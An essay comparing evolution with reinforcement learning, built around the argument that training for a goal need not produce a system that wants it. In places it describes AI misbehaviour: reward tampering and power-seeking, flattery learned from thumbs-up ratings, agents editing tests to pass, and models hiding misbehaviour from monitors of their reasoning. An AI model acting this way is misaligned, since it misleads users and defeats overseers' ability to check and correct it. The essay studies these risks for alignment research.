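# Evolution and Reinforcement Learning as Sources of Goals

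## Two optimisation processes and the argument that compares them

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both shape behaviour by scoring it. Natural selection has acted on living things for about four billion years and produced every animal that wants anything, including humans. Reinforcement learning is a family of computer science methods that AI companies use to turn a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) into a system that carries out tasks. Both are optimisation processes because they repeatedly change something, a population or a network, in a way that tends to raise some quantity.

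Writers on AI safety have long used evolution to make predictions about AI. Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans mostly care about other things. These writers argue that an AI may likewise come out of training caring about something other than what its developers trained it for. The strength of this argument depends on how similar evolution and AI training are, and judging that requires some knowledge of both.

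### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population caused by heritable variants leaving different numbers of offspring. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. First, individuals vary, because mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing new combinations. Second, offspring inherit some of that variation, so the young of a thick-furred parent tend to have thick fur. Third, the variants reproduce at different rates. In a cold valley, for example, thick-furred animals are more likely to live to breed, so the next generation contains more of them. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on whether AI systems evolve in this sense, calls these conditions a bare minimum, which both typical and marginal cases can meet.

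A small reproductive advantage can make a rare variant common. Suppose one animal in a hundred carries a variant, and carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than the rest. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent each generation, so half the population carries the variant after about 94 generations.

The fitness of a variant is its expected reproductive success in a given environment. The definition uses expected success because a well-built animal may still be killed by a falling tree, and it specifies an environment because thick fur is a burden in a desert. Inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton analysed in 1964, also counts effects on relatives who share the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal feed its sister's young can spread even if the animal has somewhat fewer young of its own. Biologists often talk as if genes wanted to spread.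 *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay that looks to animals for lessons about AI, says this habit has greatly advanced the understanding of animal behaviour, while granting that DNA wants nothing in the ordinary sense. Selection does not require animals to have any concept of fitness.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The learner, called the agent, acts and receives a reward, which is a number for that step or for the whole attempt. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and adjusting it means changing its weights, the numbers inside it.

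The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy they define. τ is one episode under that policy, such as a game or a coding task, and r_t is the reward at step t. The sum is the return of the episode. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all possible episodes, since both the world and the agent's choices involve chance.

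To raise the expected return, a computer estimates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower it, then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that raises it. Engineers usually phrase such problems as lowering an error, so the general method is called gradient descent. The formula describes what the training procedure does but doesn't specify what the agent wants, if it wants anything. A network can learn to earn a high return without representing return internally.

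### How developers train a language-model agent

Present-day language-model agents undergo RL only after pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes this as a months-long process that uses trillions of words to refine billions of weights. The weights start out random, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, and each small change makes the correct continuation a little more probable.

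The resulting network can continue almost any text but does not reliably give helpful answers. A University of New Mexico teaching page describes two further training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the kind of answers a good assistant would give, and the network learns to predict them. In the next stage, RL from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Developers also use language models instead of people to judge answers. They often add a penalty for answers that the network would have been very unlikely to give before this stage.

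Developers then use RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. Hanada's (2026) lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, cover the subject in the same order, from pretraining through human feedback to models that reason at length. Laboratories may well interleave the stages. Developers choose the material at each stage, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* stresses. They select the text and design the reward models and task environments.

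From here on, "training score" means the quantity by which a process keeps or changes learners. It is fitness in evolution and reward in RL.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains the best-known recent version of the comparison, in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". The argument's premises are roughly as follows.

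1. Natural selection kept or dropped variants by one standard, reproductive success.
2. The humans who resulted want many other things, such as sweet food, friendship and beauty. Wanting them went along with reproductive success where their ancestors lived.
3. Once intelligence and technology gave humans new options, what they wanted and what selection had favoured came apart.
4. Gradient descent, too, strengthens whatever inner mechanisms raise a score on outward behaviour, whatever those mechanisms aim at.
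5. So training an AI for X need not produce an AI that wants X. It will probably want things that went along with X during training.
6. A far more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and what it wants will then come apart from X.
7. Hardly any of the things that it might want would be best served by a world full of flourishing people, and a powerful enough AI would get its way.

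*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection would install substitutes for fitness, using the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. To store food as part of a plan to have young, a squirrel would need some grasp of winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. Animals with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, and the urge spread. The supplement explains the human sweet tooth in the same way. For people to desire nutrition itself, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how healthy foods taste, and for tying that knowledge to appetite. Tying sweetness to pleasure was far easier. Sweetness is thus a proxy goal, something a learner pursues because it went along with a high training score, though it is not that score. Much later, people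 invented sucralose, which is sweet but not nutritious.

A second reason is that training cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, any of which would produce a red barn. This reason still applies to a sophisticated learner that plans ahead, whereas the squirrel example depends on a learner too simple to understand what would serve it. The difference matters for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about helpfulness before anyone rewards them for being helpful.

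Premise 6 makes the argument urgent. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a technological upgrade turned a small gap between what people pursued and what had served them into a large one, and that he expects the same to happen with AI. On this view, a developer who finds that a gap does no harm in training still knows little about how large it will be later.

The step to premise 5 is modest and logically sound. One clear case of a process that selected for X but produced something that wants other things refutes the claim that training for X must produce a desire for X. But a single case is little evidence of how often this happens or how far the resulting desires tend to be from X. The human case supports conclusions about those questions only if gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respects caused the gap in humans.

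### The inner optimiser

The comparison is older than the book. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier dates the book's basic story mostly to writings from 2005 to 2008. Its technical vocabulary, however, comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors.

Hubinger and his co-authors call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that rank high by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches over the weights of a network. The network it finds may itself be an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. A plainer term is inner optimiser. They illustrate the idea with evolution. Plants run on responses that selection has fixed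 in them, while humans make plans and rarely judge a plan by how it would affect the frequency of their genes.

Such a system has two objectives, the one training uses to score it and the one it uses to rank its own plans. These can differ even when its behaviour looks perfect. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot is scored on how clean the floor is, but its own objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. During training, sweeping dusty floors also makes them clean, so the robot does well on both objectives. If it later has a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to sweep more.

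The paper therefore divides the developers' task into outer alignment, which means making the training score match what they intend, and inner alignment, which means making the learned objective match the training score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between goal misspecification, in which developers state the goal badly, and goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that gives the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

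Evolution had no developer and no intention behind it, so the human case can only illustrate the inner gap, between what training scores and what the trained system pursues. Some of the evidence about AI is harder to place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers flattery as an example in its supplement, where chatbots were meant to do people good but seem to have learned to do what makes people press thumbs-up. If thumbs-up was what the training scored, the model has learned something rather close to what was scored, and the developers scored the wrong thing, which is the opposite of the squirrel's case. But the book also describes this behaviour as a bare impulse to flatter, which continues even when the user is at risk of psychosis, and that resembles the squirrel's hoarding of nuts. Which description fits is an empirical question about the model's insides.

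An agent that did want its training score would not be safer as a result. Bengio and colleagues discuss reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that assigns reward and uses it to reward itself. The agent would then have reason to preserve itself and gain power so that it could keep receiving reward.

### Two conclusions

These discussions tend to combine the conclusion that a learner may not want its training score with the conclusion that it will want something alien and dangerous. The book's supplement moves from discussing squirrels to discussing human extinction within a single page, and the book itself combines the two conclusions in a sentence that calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

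The human case directly supports the first conclusion, that training produces goals other than the score. Its bearing on the second, that this would be bad for people, is less straightforward. Love, friendship and the sense of beauty are also by-products of selection for something else, and Yudkowsky and Soares say these are what they want to save, although somebody who cared only about fitness would call the outcome a disaster. The second conclusion therefore needs further claims about how predictable the learned wants are and how small a share of possible wants would leave room for humans.

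Robin Hanson argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that this argument proves too much. Its structure, he writes, applies to any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones, so we should expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. He also doubts that past training tells us nothing about what an AI will later want, and that all influence over an AI must come early. A reply to his post compares values to an engine's blueprint. Random changes will ruin the blueprint, but that is no reason to object to changes by people who know and care what an engine is for. This helps answer Hanson's point about human descendants, since parents try to pass on their values. But AI developers try to do the same, so the reply leaves open whether AI training is more like random change or engineering.

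Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist who disagree about how wide a range of AI goals would lead to an acceptable future. The pessimist supposes that a survivable future might require specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which would give randomly chosen goals about a one-in-10³⁰ chance of qualifying. He thinks current methods supply only a few of those bits. The optimist agrees that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but she suspects that a fair approximation to human values would keep much of what matters. The 100-bit figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many bits are needed.

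Collier raises a different doubt. The most capable systems learn from human text, and their misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives, such as jealousy in a chatbot, which is unpleasant but easy to understand. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, accepts that both processes can instil values that are useful only for a while, but rejects the catastrophic conclusion as too strong. This position is consistent, because instilling such values does not entail catastrophe.

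### Where the two processes may differ

Yudkowsky and Soares know that the two processes differ. *Resources for Chapter 4*, another page of their supplement, lists how they differ as one of the questions the chapter covers. The possible differences are relevant to different premises of the argument.

Several objections concern premise 4's claim that the two processes are alike. Nobody chose fitness as a standard, while developers choose the reward and can revise it. They also choose the environments, which is why some critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding. Kraus observes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check on progress, add clever tests and change course. The two processes also differ in how the score changes the learner. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, selection had to fit everything it built into about 750 megabytes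 of DNA, at a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every batch of text. Genes also build a brain that then does its own learning, so some writers think that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for training.

The starting point matters most for premise 5. Natural selection did not start with squirrels that understood winter, whereas RL starts with a network that can already explain inclusive fitness, although understanding an aim is different from having it. Premise 6 depends on whether AI abilities will jump ahead of training, as human abilities, through culture, ran ahead of genetic change. Premise 7 depends on how far human text makes a model's wants resemble human ones, and on whether a trained agent ends up with one fixed goal or many competing ones.

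Not all of these differences support optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares think people became kind partly because the genome can hold so little information. Genes could not encode complete instructions for faking friendship, so it was simpler to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model and may never need that shortcut. Anyone who rejects the comparison with evolution because the two processes are so different also loses a reason for optimism, because human kindness is then poor evidence of what AI training will produce.

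## What each process scores: reproductive fitness and reward

The argument from evolution assumes that natural selection kept or dropped variants by one standard, reproductive success. In reinforcement learning the standard is explicit, because the training procedure is designed to raise the expected return. But in most populations, selection does not steadily raise fitness, because how well an organism reproduces depends on what its neighbours do, and selection keeps changing those neighbours.

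### A contest that lowers average fitness

The usual illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by 4 units. A dove makes threats but gives way if the other animal attacks. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time and so gains 1 on average. When a dove meets a hawk, the dove gains 0 and the hawk gains 2. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages to −1. These changes in fitness are added to the offspring an animal would have had anyway.

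Let p be the share of hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{hawk: } -p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{dove: } 1 - p$$

When hawks are rare, a hawk earns almost 2 while the doves around it earn about 1, so hawks spread. Once hawks make up more than half the population, they injure each other so often that doves do better. The population therefore settles at half hawks, where both types earn 0.5. The average payoff is 1 − 2p², where p is the fraction of hawks, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread from rarity to half the population. Selection favours the fitter type at each step, but the population ends up earning half of what a population of doves would earn. An all-dove population can't last, because the first hawk to appear in it earns almost twice as much as the doves.

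Similarly, when an RL agent trains by playing against copies of itself, its win rate against an equal opponent stays at one half however good it becomes. But many of the tasks developers give to language models are not contests. A set of tests for a computer program does not get harder as the model improves, so the model's average score can rise.

### When selection does maximise something

In *When does evolution optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out exactly when evolution can be treated as maximising a quantity. They define fitness, ρ(X, E), as the long-run growth rate in environment E of a type of organism X when it is rare. The environment is everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other organisms. A new type spreads if ρ is positive and dies out if ρ is negative. The established population largely determines E, so each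 new type that spreads changes the conditions for the next one.

Selection maximises something in this setting if and only if there are two functions, ψ of the type and ϕ of the environment, such that

$$\operatorname{sign}\,\rho(X,E) = \operatorname{sign}\,[\psi(X) + \phi(E)]$$

A single number, ψ, must capture everything about a type that determines whether it can spread, and another must capture how hospitable the environment is. A type with a higher ψ can then always displace a type with a lower one, so evolution increases ψ.

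Suppose, for example, that organisms affect each other only by eating from the same food supply, and that each type needs some minimum level of food to replace itself. An established type eats the food down to its own minimum. A type with a lower minimum can still grow at that level, so it eats the supply down further and starves the first type out. Here ψ is the negative of the minimum food requirement, ϕ is the food level, and evolution ends with whichever type has the lowest requirement.

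*When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) shows that whenever evolution maximises a function ψ of the trait, it also minimises a function ϕ of the environment, so that "the worst attainable world remains", together with the types that can just cope with it. In another example, the environment acts only through an extra death rate that is the same for everybody, and evolution maximises the average death rate. An established type's population neither grows without limit nor dies out, so its long-run growth rate is zero, however many improvements its ancestors went through.

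The Hawk–Dove game fails the condition. A rare hawk can invade a population of doves and a rare dove can invade a population of hawks, so ψ would have to be higher for each than for the other. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, also makes a ranking impossible. For example, some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and they kill competitors that have neither. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that make only the antidote take over because they use less energy. Once the toxin has disappeared, bacteria that make neither take over because they also save the energy needed for the antidote, and the toxin becomes useful again.

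Metz and colleagues conclude that evolution can be treated as optimisation only when the feedback between organisms and environment is particularly simple. Gyllenberg and colleagues call such cases mathematically exceptional and suspect that textbooks are full of them because they make the mathematics easier. According to Rohr and Loeuille (2022), several works have found that evolution rarely optimises biological systems, up to the scale of whole ecosystems.

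Biologists still get good predictions by assuming that animals forage or time their breeding in the best possible way, because a type that no other type can invade has the highest fitness available in the environment it has created. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that someone who measures that environment and works out the best response to it will often predict the animal's behavior correctly. This method can't predict which environment evolution will produce.

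At any given moment, selection favours variants that out-reproduce their rivals. This is enough to support the modest premise that humans are a product of selection for reproduction, but not the stronger claim that selection raised human ancestors' scores on one fixed scale over millions of years.

### Growth of a lineage and expected reward

Selection and RL can favour different behaviour even when both score the same successes and organisms don't compete with each other. Fitness is an average, and over many generations the choice of what to average over makes a large difference.

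Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a lineage, a population of copies of one AI agent, in which every copy must choose between completing its assigned task and respecting a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and respecting the rule in the other 20 per cent. Within a generation, it rewards the same action for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the other copies leave none.

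A copy that wants the best odds for itself should always choose the task. But if all the copies do this, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage in which a share f of the copies chooses the task grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Growth over many generations is a product of such factors, so the relevant average is the average of their logarithms:

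$$g(f) = \ln m + 0.8 \ln f + 0.2 \ln (1-f)$$

This is highest at f = 0.8, where the lineage's split matches the frequencies of reward. The table compares that mix with two others. The last two columns use m = 2.

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Mean log growth, relative to ln m | Typical growth per generation | Expected growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | −0.500 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
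| 90% | 74% | −0.545 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 100% | 80% | −∞ | extinct | 1.60 |

The gap between −0.500 and −0.545 compounds with each generation. If the two lineages start at equal size, after 100 generations the 90/10 lineage is typically a little over 1 per cent of the size of the 80/20 lineage.

In the last column, the lineage that dies out has the highest expected growth. After ten generations, a lineage that always chooses the task has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving, and if it survives, it has grown 1,024-fold. Its expected size is therefore about 110 times the original, compared with about 22 times for the 80/20 mix. Nearly all of that expected size comes from a lucky outcome that becomes rarer every generation. Natural selection works on the lineages that survive, which are almost always the mix. Desert plants face a similar problem. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted after the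 first rain, one drought could end its line, and some species have seeds that wait in the ground for another year.

Standard RL, by contrast, maximises expected return. If a success counts as 1, a policy that chooses the task with probability f has an expected return of 0.2 + 0.6f, which is highest at f = 1. A failed episode lowers the average slightly but does no further damage. Brennan and colleagues saw this difference in small neural networks. They trained some with REINFORCE, a simple RL method that makes a network repeat its own rewarded actions. These networks moved towards always taking whichever action the environment rewarded more often. Other networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and acted with the predicted probabilities. When trained on their whole history, they came very close to the mix of actions that produces the fastest growth. Both kinds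 of network had the same information about the environment.

Hedging helps the lineage here only because all copies share the same luck, so it does not follow that evolution generally favours hedging and RL favours gambling. If each copy faced an independent draw, some would succeed in every generation, and always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If the luck is shared in half of the generations, the best share of copies choosing the task is 88 per cent, by the paper's calculation.

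The result also depends on how bad failure is. If m is 2 and an unsuccessful copy leaves one descendant instead of zero, the same method of averaging logarithms shows that the lineage that always chooses the task wins. Brennan and colleagues also assume that the population is so large that shares are exact and that the environment's frequencies stay constant, and they say that relaxing their assumptions can change the best mix. They don't claim that the networks' behaviour carries over to deployed language models. For ordinary animals, expected reproductive success will often be a good enough summary, because much of their luck is individual and few of their mistakes are fatal to everybody at once.

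### A lineage that only ever did its task

The paper mainly examines what happens when the scoring changes. It calls an environment a sandbox if an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task. In a sandbox, a lineage that always chooses the task grows by a factor of m in each generation, while the 80/20 lineage grows by only 0.8m. After 20 generations, the mixed lineage is about 1 per cent of the other's size. The copies that would have respected the rule only reduce their lineage's growth there, whatever the designers hoped for, because selection responds only to what the copies do.

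Then the environment starts to reward conduct as well. If it does so in a fifth of generations, the task-only lineage lasts five generations on average. In the paper's larger simulation, with 144 situations of varying stakes, the environment rewards conduct in 61 per cent of generations, and the lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. High performance in the sandbox did not indicate fitness for the later environment, and the selection that produced that performance had removed the variation that could have saved the lineage.

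For an AI model, extinction has to mean something like a developer withdrawing a version. Developers can also retrain a model, so Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that learns from what its environment has rewarded. It keeps a count for each situation and chooses the task about as often as the task has been rewarded there. After 100 rounds in a sandbox, the agent chooses the task 99 per cent of the time in a situation where people never reward the task. It then needs about 100 rounds among people before it chooses conduct half the time.

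If the order is reversed and the agent first learns for 100 rounds from people who always reward conduct, it needs 100 sandbox rounds before it leans towards the task, but somebody who checks one randomly chosen copy per round will probably catch a violation within the first 12. These figures assume an idealised learner with perfect memory. A learner that gives more weight to recent rounds loses its earlier training much faster. In one of the paper's cases, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse any amount of earlier learning.

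Designers could instead put both objectives into the score from the start, with a fixed weight on each. In one situation in the paper's model, people never reward the task, but the best-fitting weights still make the agent choose it more often than not once it is valuable enough. This happens because the same weights apply in every situation, including those where people accept slightly worse conduct for a large gain on the task, so they can't rule anything out completely.

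### Whether one number can describe a living thing's aims

This difficulty with fixed weights is close to a broader complaint about RL's reward hypothesis, the view that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things do not fit this hypothesis. They start from Bowling and colleagues' (2023) theorem that a reward function can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and they think organisms break at least two of these.

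The axiom of independence says that if you prefer B to A, you should still prefer B after mixing each with the same third option. Hamidi and Deacon's counterexample is an animal that wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death within a budget. In an invented example, the budget is a 2 per cent risk per day. Foraging in the open yields 10 units of food at a 4 per cent risk, foraging under cover yields 5 units at 1 per cent, and staying home yields nothing at no risk. The animal prefers cover because the open is over budget. If it stays home on half of its days in either case, the open option averages 5 units at 2 per cent, which is within budget, while the covered option averages only 2.5 units, so the animal now prefers the open. Ranking options by the expected value of a single reward can't produce this reversal, because mixing in the same third option changes both expected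 values in the same way.

If the animal could only stay home or forage in the open, its best plan would be to forage half the time. A scalar reward can never make a random mixture like this strictly better than every definite choice. The 80/20 lineage is another case where a mixture is best, but a single score can account for it if we treat the whole lineage as the agent, its split as the action, and log growth as the reward. The choice of agent matters because a single copy has no reason of its own to hedge.

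Hamidi and Deacon's other argument seems weaker to me than this one. Under the axiom of completeness, an agent can compare any two outcomes. They object that grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked against each other, since each survives in its own niche. That is true of species, but the axiom is about one agent's preferences. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nobody could rank it against grass.

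Brennan and colleagues accept the theorem, and they grant that having many drives is no obstacle in itself, because a formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, with weights that depend on circumstances. A hard limit on an average does not fit this approach. Developers who want an AI agent to respect such limits face the same problem, and Brennan and colleagues mention existing methods that add explicit constraints to RL for this reason. The contrast between scalar reward and constrained goals therefore doesn't neatly match the division between machines and animals.

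### How fixed a reward is in practice

During a training run, reward seems more stable than fitness, because there is usually a definite rule for assigning it and that rule does not change in response to the agent's improvement. But over the whole development of a model, the rule changes often, in at least three ways.

Developers retrain reward models because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of behaviour that people have judged, and training moves the agent away from that behaviour. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, and they dealt with this problem by collecting more comparisons as the agents learned. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

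Developers also change the mixture of tasks. This alters the objective even if every grader stays the same, because the expected return is an average over tasks. For example, one policy might score 0.9 on coding and 0.4 on conversation, while another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If four tasks in five are coding tasks, the first policy has the higher return, 0.80 against 0.72. With equal numbers of each, the second policy has the higher return, 0.75 against 0.65.

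Developers also add reward signals or patch graders that turned out to reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

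Patches to the reward can also go wrong. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough training pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it, because they were penalised only when it was detected.

Neither process has a fixed objective. Thick fur that helped an animal can harm it when the climate warms, and flattery that raised a model's reward can lower it under a new grader. In reinforcement learning, developers can change the scoring on purpose, but this only helps with faults they notice while they can still retrain the model.

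A more important difference than stability is that fitness can't be mistaken in the way a reward can, because there is no intention behind it. If a coding agent gets full marks by editing the tests, its reward is high for something the developers did not want. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest also uses a trick, but its chicks count fully toward its fitness. Evolution therefore has no counterpart to reward hacking at the level of fitness, and it provides no examples of what happens when powerful learners train against a faulty score.

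### Whether fitness is a target at all

Some critics of the argument from evolution would go further and stop calling fitness an objective. In their example, a breeder prefers pale moths. One gene has a pale version and a dark version, and 60 per cent of the gene copies in her 100 moths are pale. She breeds all the moths with two pale copies, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each pale copy leaves an average of 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These figures are the fitnesses of the two versions, but they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for pale wings, which was her aim. The calculation would be the same if birds did the selecting.

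On this view, evolution selected for a long and changing list of traits, and "fitness" means the strength of selection on whichever traits were under selection at the time. We should therefore never have expected humans to want fitness itself, only the things on the list, such as sex, status and the safety of their children, which people do still want. The critics find this mildly reassuring about AI, because the human case suggests that a trait will last if developers reward it throughout training.

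One reply from defenders of the argument is that this objection describes evolution and AI training at different levels of detail. When an AI learns the board game Go through self-play, some tactics win early in training and lose later, once its opponents have learned to counter them. One could say that training selected for a changing list of tactics, yet everyone agrees that it rewarded winning. The critics answer that a won position in Go always looks much the same, whereas selection on the toxic bacteria reverses direction. This answer is only partly convincing, because leaving more descendants also looks much the same in every case.

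Another reply is that the argument needs only some wants abstract enough to lead to new actions in new circumstances, not a single objective. Curiosity and the fear of death are old, but they led people to wipe out smallpox only recently. An AI with similarly abstract drives could behave in ways there was no sign of during training. The critics accept this but are more optimistic about it. Our distant ancestors would have understood why someone would want to end a disease, and if an AI's drives carried over to new situations just as recognisably, people would probably be pleased.

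The two sides disagree most sharply about sperm banks, though they agree on the facts. A man who donated regularly could have hundreds of children with almost no effort, yet hardly any man tries to. This is an enormous failure to pursue what selection favoured if the standard is fitness, but not if the standard is the list of traits, because no ancestor ever came across a sperm bank and selection never acted on how people respond to one.

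Which description is more useful depends on what the developers want. If they would be content for an AI to keep wanting whatever they directly rewarded, the list of traits is the better guide, and the human record is fairly encouraging. But developers usually reward a behaviour as a means to something else. They reward passing tests, for example, because they want software that works, including in situations that no test covered. Developers in that position have to worry about cases like the sperm bank, where people still have all their old wants but those wants no longer lead to reproduction as they once did.

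## Open worlds and chosen training environments

Human evolution could not prepare men for sperm banks because it took place in an open world. An open world has no set task, new challenges can arise at any time, and the other agents in it are changing too. An AI agent is usually trained in a more closed world, where developers choose the problems and can repeat them. How much this difference weakens the argument from evolution depends on how closed training environments are and how much developers gain from controlling them.

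Nature is open partly because of coevolution, in which species change in response to each other. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry a nerve poison that kills most animals that eat them. Common garter snakes in the same region have mutations that keep the poison from blocking their nerves. More poisonous newts survive better where resistant snakes are common, and their spread in turn gives more resistant snakes an advantage. In some places, the snakes have become so resistant that they can eat any local newt.

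Organisms also change their surroundings, and this affects which variants do well. Biologists call this niche construction. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals, and their kidney-like organs still suit fresh water better than dry land. The worms survive on land because their burrowing and mucus make it easier to draw water from the soil, which weakens selection for better kidneys.

Most RL training leaves little room for either process. The environment resets at the end of each episode, which erases any changes the agent made to it. The reset also gives an agent that failed another attempt, whereas a population of animals that dies out gets none.

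### A simulated world without second attempts

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, built a simulated ecosystem that works more like nature in this respect. Its inhabitants, called Ents, move around, eat plants, bear young and live for at most about 200 seconds of simulated time. If they all die, the experiment is over. The Ents share one neural network, and RL trains it on their pooled experience. The reward at each step is

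$$R = \theta_{\text{food}}\, f + \theta_{\text{young}}\, b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\, p + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \theta_j\, \Delta C_j$$

Here f is the food eaten, b the number of offspring, p the pain suffered, and ΔC_j the change in the Ent's holdings of each of four goods, one of which is coins. Each coefficient θ sets how much one term counts. Bailey started the coefficients at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for an early death and 0.3 for each coin, although coins are useless and take time and energy to collect.

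In some experiments the coefficients can change from one generation to the next. A mother passes on her own coefficients and a record of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have earned by a given age. Her young start with a slightly higher coefficient for coins if she has earned more from coins than expected, and a slightly lower one if she has earned less. Ents that spend their lives on coins have few young, so most of the adjustments come from Ents that collect less. This process is closer to a mixture of selection and teaching than to natural selection alone, because in animals a mother's experience does not change the genes behind her offspring's appetites.

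Bailey first switched off all learning and inheritance of changes, and dropped coins at ten constant rates, with ten runs at each. The population was unharmed at rates up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but always died out at 50 or more. In the second experiment, the supply started at 10 coins every ten seconds and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slow version and 150 in the fast one. The table shows how many populations survived and, where none did, the mean time to collapse.

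| What could change | Slow rise in coins | Fast rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Genes for the body | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Policy | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Policy and genes | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Policy and reward coefficients | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, coefficients and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

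All 80 populations with fixed coefficients died out, although learning extended their survival by more than 50%. When only the policy and the coefficients could change, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 and most populations survived. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

An Ent that skipped some coins, ate more and lived longer would have earned more even under the original reward, so the comparison does not show that every fixed reward fails in an open world. Bailey says that the learners did not find this behaviour before their population collapsed, but might have found it with many repeated attempts. Ordinary RL provides those attempts, so the comparison is mainly evidence about fixed rewards in worlds where failure is final.

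The genes in the table control traits such as body size and lifespan. When coins rose quickly, letting these genes vary was fatal even for Ents with adjustable coefficients, probably because the harm from bad variants outweighed the benefit from good ones. When coins rose slowly, the Ents evolved smaller bodies and shorter lives, and they became so numerous that they could collect almost every coin and still replace themselves.

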